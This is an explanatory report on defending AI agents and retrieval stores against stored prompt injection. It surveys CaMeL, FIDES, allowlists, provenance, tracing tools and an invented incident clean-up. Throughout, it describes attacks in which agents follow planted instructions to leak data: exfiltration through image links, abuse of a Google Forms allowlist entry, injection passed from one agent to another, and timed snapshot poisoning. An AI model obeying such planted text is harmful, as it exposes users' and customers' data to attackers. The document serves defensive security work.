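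*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, tested two ways of doing this automatically. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. Without protection, 152 injections succeeded.

In the first method, the model reads the user's request and discards the tools it won't need before it reads anything else. This reduced the number of successful injections to 20. The method can't help when the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. For example, if the user wants to send an email, the agent has to keep its email tool.

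With the second method, the software blocks consequential actions, such as payments, only after untrusted text enters the context. No injections succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks in three of the four settings. The travel tasks were unaffected because many of them used only tools that the rules still allowed.

### Marking stored text as data

Marking aims to prevent activation. In spotlighting, the application puts labels around retrieved text or encodes it so that the model can tell where it came from. A related technique, sandwich prompting, repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Both add little overhead and are easy to build into an existing agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they depend on what the model has learned and offer no hard guarantee. Marking lowers the activation rate but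 leaves the agent's access unchanged, so it is best used alongside the other measures.

### Asking a person first

When the software requires confirmation, the model can still follow a planted instruction, but an employee must approve the action before the software sends an email or changes a record. The approval request should show the actual recipient and content, taken directly from the tool call. If the model writes the description instead, an attacker who controls the model can make that description misleading.

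Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent asks an employee for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The employee will approve harmless requests for about 250 working days, on average, before a malicious one appears. Staying alert for that long is hard, so a company should require confirmation only for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

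Confirmation also covers only what the software classifies as an action. In ForcedLeak, the browser sent out the customer data when it loaded an image in the agent's answer, and few companies would ask an employee to approve each answer before the software displays it.

### Restricting addresses

Lists of permitted addresses are meant to stop data from leaving that way. A Content Security Policy and Salesforce's Trusted URLs both use such a list, but different software enforces each one.

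The browser enforces a Content Security Policy when it is about to load something. Because the same program checks the address and loads it, the address can't be interpreted one way during the check and another way during the load. But the policy doesn't cover requests from other systems, such as Slack's link previews, and it doesn't normally stop a user from clicking a harmful link.

Trusted URLs checks the agent's answer before anyone sees it, so it can remove links as well as images. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators can use an asterisk to permit a group of related addresses, and each address they add applies throughout the company's Salesforce system, not just to agents. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore also use an address that someone added years ago for an unrelated page.

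Salesforce said in 2025 that enforcing the list would "ensure no malicious links are called or generated", The Hacker News reported. SalesBleed got past the list because the filter and the browser handled the text differently, which can happen with any allowlist when one program checks the text and another displays it.

Adding the missed strings to the checker fixes only the known cases. A better design parses the answer once, keeps the permitted links and images it recognises, and encodes everything else as plain text. If the checker fails to recognise an address, the employee sees odd characters and the browser requests nothing. An even better design has the model return only a record number, from which the application builds the link.

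A list can also fail when both programs read it correctly. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one email made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical messages. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can save data in the address of a request, so the attacker only had to create one. Companies should therefore avoid listing domains where anyone can open an account and collect data.

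### CaMeL: planning before reading

The measures so far restrict an agent that still reads the attacker's text and chooses its next step in the same context. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates reading from choosing. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

The planning model writes a short Python program from the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It never receives the tools' output. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result in a variable. When a step requires a language model to process text, such as summarising it, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.

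The interpreter also records which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check a security policy, such as a rule against emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Stored text can't add a step to the program, though it can affect which branch runs if the planner wrote a branch that depends on it. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the model that writes the program never reads it.

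Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The team, which included one of the original CaMeL researchers, divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each configuration. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
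| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The user asked the main agent to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main agent got the summary without its planner seeing the text, then put the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address. The attack worked even though each agent was secure on its own.

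Multi-CaMeL, a successor to CaMeL proposed in 2026, gives each agent one input for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This design would also suit ServiceNow's arrangement, in which one agent reads tickets and others act.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed. For the best models, CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it than these measurements are.

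### What CaMeL costs

The planner must specify how to handle data it hasn't seen. It needs the format of each tool's results in advance, and it can't change the plan when a result is unexpected. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 points for the strongest two.

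These tests used no security policies, so they measure only the performance lost by separating planning from reading. Policies can reduce performance much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks it could complete.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, CaMeL marks only the values changed by steps it runs, so a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. CaMeL also retries after a blocked attempt, and an attacker who could repeat this often enough could learn a secret one bit at a time. These gaps can leak secrets through the planner's program, but they don't let an attacker use a planted lead to write a new program.

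LLMbda, their own system, labels every value and has computer-checked security proofs. An agent built with it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. The test covered only banking, one of AgentDojo's four settings.

### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner see trusted results and change its plan as it goes. The system attaches two labels to each piece of data.

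The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and when the agent combines several pieces, only people on every list may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The software permits a message based on data *x₁* to *xₙ* only if

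*recipients ⊆ readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)*

A second rule permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Ordinary code checks both rules before each tool call, so the model's output can't override them.

If the planner read every untrusted result, its context would soon become untrusted and the software would block most actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted fields in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name, but it can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, which makes the context untrusted from then on.

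When the planner needs to know only one thing about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, the software can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to send out the customer list. A company may therefore decide to let the agent act on such an answer. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers in their evaluation.

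With the rules switched on, the researchers counted no successful injections. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected them and found that none had really succeeded. Without the rules, 21 injections succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following what it read.

The zero depends partly on how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were based on advance knowledge of where attacks could appear. A company would have to decide for itself which fields to trust, and a planted wiki page labelled as trusted would pass every check.

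This table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average across the four settings falls from 84 per cent for the unprotected agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. For GPT-4o, the loss is hard to call modest, as Costa and colleagues do. Some of the loss came from the model confusing variables or failing to use the quarantined model. OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

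FIDES fails other tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because an attacker could have planted instructions in the file.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). The documentation describes a further confidentiality label for data tied to a particular user's identity.

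### The new leads in both systems

A salesperson asks an agent to summarise today's new leads. One lead contains an instruction to query the Accounts table and include the results in the answer, much as in SalesBleed.

In CaMeL, the planner might write this program, simplified here:

```
leads = get_leads(created="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these leads", leads)
show(summary)
```

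The planner finishes before the interpreter fetches any leads. The quarantined model then reads the planted instruction and may try to follow it. But it has no tool for querying accounts, and the program doesn't contain such a query, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary.

In FIDES, the planner requests the leads and receives their dates and record numbers, with variable names in place of the text that strangers wrote. It passes the variables to a quarantined model and gives the salesperson the result. If the planner instead reads the planted lead's text, it may follow the instruction and request the account data. The software blocks that query if the company's rules count reading accounts as a consequential action. Otherwise the query goes through, but the software would still block an attempt to email the results to a stranger.

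Data can still leak from both systems. The quarantined model reads all the new leads together, so the planted lead can make it put the other leads' email addresses into an image link, as in ForcedLeak. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls, although they note that a developer can extend the checks. The application therefore needs to restrict where such links can point. It could also summarise each lead in a separate call, so that the planted lead never shares a context with another lead's data.

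Suppose the salesperson also wants to know which leads come from existing customers. CaMeL's program would extract the company name from each lead and look it up in Accounts. An attacker could enter a rival's name and bring that company's details into the salesperson's summary, but couldn't make the agent fetch the whole table.

If the salesperson tells the agent to do whatever leads ask, neither system can carry out the request safely. The developer would have to define a short list of permitted responses, such as sending a brochure or booking a call, and let leads choose only from that list.

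### What these designs don't stop

Neither design stops a planted false fact. If a wiki page gives the wrong refund period, CaMeL's planner will write a correct program and the quarantined model will read the page accurately, but the customer will still get the wrong answer, even though every step was authorised. This is a large gap, because false facts were the most successful kind of attack in Xie and colleagues' tests.

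FIDES can at least label the answer as untrusted, and the application could show that label to the reader. A company could also forbid the agent from using untrusted values in important fields, such as the account number for a payment. Both measures depend on an accurate record of who wrote each entry.

An instruction can also corrupt the quarantined model's output. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. The salesperson might conclude that no interesting leads came in that day.

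### How much usefulness is left

The main objection to confirmation and narrow permissions is that people buy agents to avoid doing the work themselves. Costello acknowledged this about ServiceNow to AdExchanger. FIDES and CaMeL each left a large share of ordinary tasks undone in some tested settings, which supports the objection.

But the losses depend heavily on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose its steps. It had to in only 5 per cent of workspace tasks, compared with 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks. An agent that summarises leads or answers questions from a wiki can have its steps fixed in advance, so it should lose little. Better models also reduce the losses, as the results for o1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggest.

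Labels could also reduce how often employees have to confirm an agent's actions. The software would require confirmation only when untrusted text might have influenced a consequential action, and the agent would do everything else alone. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* presents the technique as a step towards secure, autonomous agents.

This reply is convincing for agents that mostly read and report, but weaker for a support agent whose job is to give strangers what they ask for, because the untrusted text is the request. The company can still limit what each request can do, for example by letting the agent refund up to €50 to the card that paid for the order and sending anything larger to an employee. An attacker who manipulates the model could then get a small refund on their own order, but not someone else's money.

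## Keeping the data clean and removing a planted entry

FIDES can block a payment that depends on a stranger's text, but only if the company recorded that a stranger wrote it. Neither FIDES nor CaMeL can correct a wiki page that gives the wrong refund period. Both problems have to be solved in the knowledge store.

Researchers have tested little of this work. Xu and colleagues classify four defence papers as protecting the store. Two are about recording where text came from. D-RAG decentralises those records along with access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to its sources. The other two trace a bad answer back to the planted text. Most of the routine measures below come from official advice or common database practice. They are sensible, but there are no good figures for how many stored injections they prevent.

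### Knowing who wrote each passage

A company first needs an inventory of its write paths that lists who can use each one, which store the text enters and which assistants read that store. The easiest paths to forget are those no employee operates, such as a nightly copy of a supplier's manual or the notes an agent saves for itself.

Provenance is a record of who wrote a piece of text, when, and through which write path. The software should create it when the text arrives, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed, append-only record, which an attacker can't change unnoticed.

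Indexing also has to preserve the record. When the software splits a wiki page into passages, it should attach the page's number, version, author and write path to each one. If it keeps only the text and a title, the assistant can't distinguish a contractor's sentence from the finance director's, and an investigator can't easily find all the passages from one page.

When a page has several authors, it is safer to label each passage with its least trusted contributor, which the software can work out by comparing versions, than to rely on a "last edited by" field. If the finance director wrote the refunds page, a contractor added a paragraph, and an employee then corrected a comma, that field would show the employee as the author of the whole page. Summaries need the same rule, so a help article that an agent writes from a customer's ticket should count as the customer's text until an employee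 has checked it.

Provenance doesn't establish that a text is true or harmless. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the provenance record will name the account's owner. But once the company discovers the theft, it can use the record to find everything else written from that account.

### A separate index for outsiders' text

An assistant can answer most questions about company policy without text from strangers. A company can put wiki pages in one index and tickets, leads and emails in another, and have the assistant search only the wiki index when an employee asks about refunds. That search can't return a planted ticket, however closely its wording matches the question. OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) similarly advises developers to separate and identify untrusted content.

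In the earlier example, the assistant answers 2,000 queries a day. If 300 of them concern tickets or leads, an outsider's entry can reach at most those 300 when the data is separated. Separation doesn't protect those 300 queries, so it wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak or SalesBleed, in which employees asked about the planted lead. It can also leave other queries unanswered, because sometimes the only account of a fault is in a customer's ticket.

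One index with a filter on the provenance field would work equally well if ordinary software applies the filter. If the model chooses which index to search, a planted instruction it has already read could cause it to search the other one.

### Owners, review dates and expiry

Each wiki page should have a named owner and a date for its next review. The planted refunds page causes about one activation a day. If its owner reads it every 90 days, an entry planted at a random time stays up for 45 days on average before the next reading and causes about 45 activations. Weekly reading would cut that to three or four. Both figures assume that the owner notices the planted text, which is more likely if it is a strange instruction than if it is a changed number.

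A team can realistically set aside time each week to read the few wiki pages that contain payment details or password reset instructions, but not the whole wiki.

The company can automatically hide old leads and tickets from the assistant. In the fictional theft from the wholesaler, the planted lead took effect 42 days after it was entered. A rule that hid untouched leads from the assistant after 30 days would have prevented that. The company should archive old records rather than delete them, since investigators may need them. Hiding old records gives no protection against a planted entry that someone asks about the next morning.

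### What Wikipedia's patrols achieve

Wikipedia has let strangers edit its pages for a quarter of a century, so it has long experience of dealing with bad edits. Volunteers check a public feed of every change, editors receive alerts about pages they follow, and bots undo edits that look like vandalism. Because the site keeps every version of a page, anyone can restore the previous one in a few seconds.

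Wikipedia editors usually remove obvious damage quickly. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with History Flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) found that half of all mass deletions in the site's early years lasted less than 2.8 minutes. The mean was 7.7 days because a few lasted very long. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2007) estimated that editors repaired 42 per cent of damage almost at once, before it was likely to affect a reader.

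Bots account for much of that speed. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG was out of service, editors took almost twice as long to undo bad edits, although they did eventually undo them.

These figures are old, and a company shouldn't expect to match them. A deleted page is much easier to notice than a wrong refund period. Wikipedia also has thousands of volunteers who check other people's edits. Some pages on a company wiki may have no human readers now that employees ask the assistant instead.

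Another of Wikipedia's practices suits companies better. On some protected pages, an edit by a new or unregistered user stays hidden from ordinary readers until an experienced editor accepts it. Similarly, a company could let employees see a wiki edit immediately but index it for its assistant only after the page's owner approves it. To keep the work manageable, it could require approval only for sensitive pages and for edits by contractors or agents.

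### The snapshot problem

Quickly undoing a malicious edit protects people who read the live page, but an assistant usually reads an indexed copy. Suppose the indexing job runs at 2:00 a.m. every night. An attacker edits the refunds page at 1:59, and an employee undoes the edit at 2:02. The planted text was on the wiki for three minutes, but it will stay in the index for 24 hours, and the assistant will read it about 20 times.

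If a careless vandal makes an edit at a random time of day and it lasts 2.8 minutes, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of being live when a nightly job reads the page. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the edit so that the job is nearly certain to read it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes how an attacker could plant text in Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which developers often use as training data instead of the live site. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and edit it just beforehand. Moderators might undo the edit minutes later, but it would remain in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else had intervened. They suggested randomising the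 order or giving moderators time to correct a snapshot before its release.

A company could do the equivalent by having its indexing job skip any page version less than a day old and use the last version that stood for at least a day. Planted text that someone reverts within a day would then never enter the index. Genuine corrections would also arrive a day late, so page owners need a way to publish urgent ones immediately. The software should also reindex a page as soon as someone reverts an edit to it.

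### Tracing a bad answer with RAGForensics

A planted entry will eventually get past these measures. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented RAGForensics, which they describe as the first system for tracing a bad answer to the texts that caused it.

RAGForensics starts with a user's report of the question and the bad answer. Suppose an employee reports that the assistant sent a customer to an unknown website for a refund. RAGForensics repeats the search for that question and gets, say, five passages. It then gives a language model the question, the reported answer and one passage at a time, and asks whether the passage is meant to produce that answer. The model must ignore whether the answer is true and briefly explain its judgement before giving a yes or no.

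If the model flags two passages, RAGForensics sets them aside and searches again. The next two passages take their places, and the model checks those. RAGForensics stops when it has five passages that the model has not flagged. Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted ten passages when the search returns only five. If the company deleted just those five, the other five would move up and produce the same answer.

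The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 bad answers for each of three attacks on three public collections. One attack planted instructions, and the other two planted false statements. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the genuine ones. It remained effective against an adaptive attack that added a sentence claiming that the text supported the correct answer. A second adaptive attack, which put the correct answer inside the planted text, raised the share it missed to 4.7 per cent at worst.

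Removing the flagged texts stopped the attack on two collections and reduced its success rate to between 6 and 12 per cent on the third. But the assistant then answered only 40 to 84 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the attack and collection, probably because the genuine passages didn't always contain the answer. When the researchers added a short correct text for each question and told the model to prefer it, accuracy rose to at least 96 per cent. A company that removes a false refund period therefore needs to check that the store contains the correct one.

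The RAGForensics paper gives no figures for cost. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, which proposes the competing method TRACE, rebuilt RAGForensics with three small open models. In its tests, the rebuilt versions took 5 to 17 seconds per question and found 85 to 99 per cent of attacks. The cost of running them is trivial compared with the cost of an employee's time.

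### Where tracing fails

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious weakness in RAGForensics, an earlier system built by largely the same team. In tests on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 per cent of the planted texts on two collections. Across all five collections, the attacks still succeeded 55 to 97 per cent of the time after the researchers deleted the texts it had flagged. The researchers blame instructions in the planted texts for misleading the model doing the checking, so a tracing tool that reads planted text is itself open to prompt injection.

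Their new system, RAGOrigin, scores the texts instead of asking a model to judge each one. It first ranks them by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of five, continuing down the ranking until half of the groups no longer produce the bad answer. It then scores each text in those groups on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question, and how much it raises the probability of the bad answer. A clustering algorithm divides the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, and RAGOrigin flags the high-scoring one.

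In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed at most 1 per cent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of genuine ones, including in the refusal attacks. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the outside model. Zhang and colleagues say RAGForensics costs about the same. Because the algorithm always divides the texts into two groups, it will flag something even when the bad answer was a model error. An employee should therefore read the flagged texts before deleting them.

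Both systems depend on somebody reporting the misleading answer. If the refunds page misleads one person a day and one in twenty of those people complains, the company will wait 20 days on average for its first report. TRACE doesn't need a report because it runs before the assistant answers. But in its balanced setting it raised a false alarm for 13 per cent of harmless questions, or about 260 a day for this assistant. When several genuine passages supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39 per cent.

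A theft like the wholesaler's produces no bad answer to report. The tests of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin all began with a wrong answer or a refusal, so they don't show whether either can trace such a theft.

### Replaying the conversation

RAGCharacter, a system from *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), could be adapted to that case. It hides one passage of the logged prompt and runs the model again. If the bad answer disappears, the hidden passage was probably responsible. The system then repeats the test on sentences and phrases within that passage until it finds a short stretch of text that has the same effect when hidden.

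This precision is useful because a planted sentence may be in the middle of a good page. Deleting the whole passage loses genuine information, but leaving part of the planted text is risky because, as Cui and Liu point out, it may work again after the company divides the page into different passages. In their own question-answering benchmark, RAGCharacter gave the best balance of accuracy and restraint.

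For the wholesaler, an investigator could watch for the unrequested query for email addresses instead of a wrong answer. The investigator could hide half of the 60 leads the assistant had read, then half of the remaining suspects each round, and identify a single responsible lead in six rounds. These tests must use dummy tools so that they don't repeat the theft.

That works only if the attack is consistent. If the instruction takes effect in 5 per cent of readings, one replay without the attack is almost no evidence that the instruction is absent. Each round would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack at least once, so it may be quicker to read the 60 leads.

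### Logs that have to exist beforehand

RAGCharacter needs the search's ranked list of passages, the passages the application put in the prompt, the complete prompt and the answer. An agent requires more because it can also take actions.

| Log | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Passages found and passages loaded, with their record numbers | Which conversations read the planted entry? |
| Version of each record | What did the entry contain on that day? |
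| Full prompt and answer | What exactly did the model read and write? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | What did the agent do, and with whose data? |
| Texts and notes that agents wrote, with their sources | Where might copies be? |
| Edits to each record, with account and write path | Who planted it, and what else did they write? |

OWASP advises keeping detailed retrieval logs that cannot be altered, and the NCSC's David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Neither gives a test of how much these logs speed up investigations.

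The version numbers are easy to overlook, but without them a later edit can hide what the assistant read.

Companies should also keep these logs for longer than a planted entry is likely to stay dormant. Access should be strictly limited because full prompts contain customer data. No assistant should search the logs during ordinary work, since they also contain the planted text.

### One incident from report to closure

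In this invented example, an attacker uses a contractor's stolen account on 20 April to add a paragraph to the refunds page. The paragraph instructs any assistant reading the page to send customers to a website that collects card numbers. Support staff pass the address on to customers, one of whom complains on 12 May.

The company first freezes the page. An administrator blocks its record number in every index, so that no assistant can load it, and saves a copy with its full history. The administrator also suspends the contractor's account and stops agents from writing articles or notes, because an agent that had saved the address might put it back during the clean-up. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise advised organisations in its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) to contain an incident and preserve evidence before removing anything. NIST replaced the guide in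 2025 with broader recommendations.

Next, the team looks for copies. It searches every store for the website's address, then for passages with similar wording, since an agent may have paraphrased the paragraph. It also reads everything the contractor's account has written since the theft and everything agents wrote after loading the page. It finds a help article and three notes in an agent's memory.

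The team then lists every conversation that loaded the page or one of the copies. At 20 readings a day, the page alone was loaded in about 440 conversations over 22 days. With an activation rate of 5 per cent, about 22 of them should contain the attacker's address, and a text search finds the ones that do. The team also checks the tool calls in all 440, because the paragraph may have caused actions that don't appear in the answers. It contacts the affected customers so that they can cancel their cards.

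Only then does the team delete the text. Suppose that it had simply deleted the wiki page on 12 May. The attack could have continued from any of these places:

| Where the text remains | Why deleting the page isn't enough | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passage index | The nightly job adds new and changed pages but doesn't notice missing ones | Delete every passage with the page's record number |
| Cached answers | The software reuses a saved answer when someone repeats a question | Clear all answers that drew on the page or its copies |
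| Help article | It is a separate page with its own number | Correct or delete it, then index it again |
| Agent memory | The agent saved the address as a fact about refunds | Delete the notes and any later notes based on them |
| Old versions of the page | An employee could restore one by mistake | Hide them from staff and assistants, but keep the evidence copy |
| Backups | Restoring a backup brings the page back | Keep a list of deleted records and apply it after every restore |

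Deleting the whole refunds page would also leave the assistant without the company's rules. The team should compare versions, remove the planted paragraph and keep genuine changes colleagues have made since 20 April. The page's owner then confirms that the rest is correct.

To check the removal, the team searches each store again for the address and the record numbers. It also asks the assistant the original questions and checks that the planted passage no longer loads, since the assistant could answer correctly by chance even if it did.

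The incident can close when the contractor has new credentials and agents are allowed to write again. The list of deleted records has to remain in use for at least as long as any backup from before the clean-up exists. Otherwise, restoring one of those backups after a server failure in August could bring the paragraph back, with a normal-looking history and no attacker involved.
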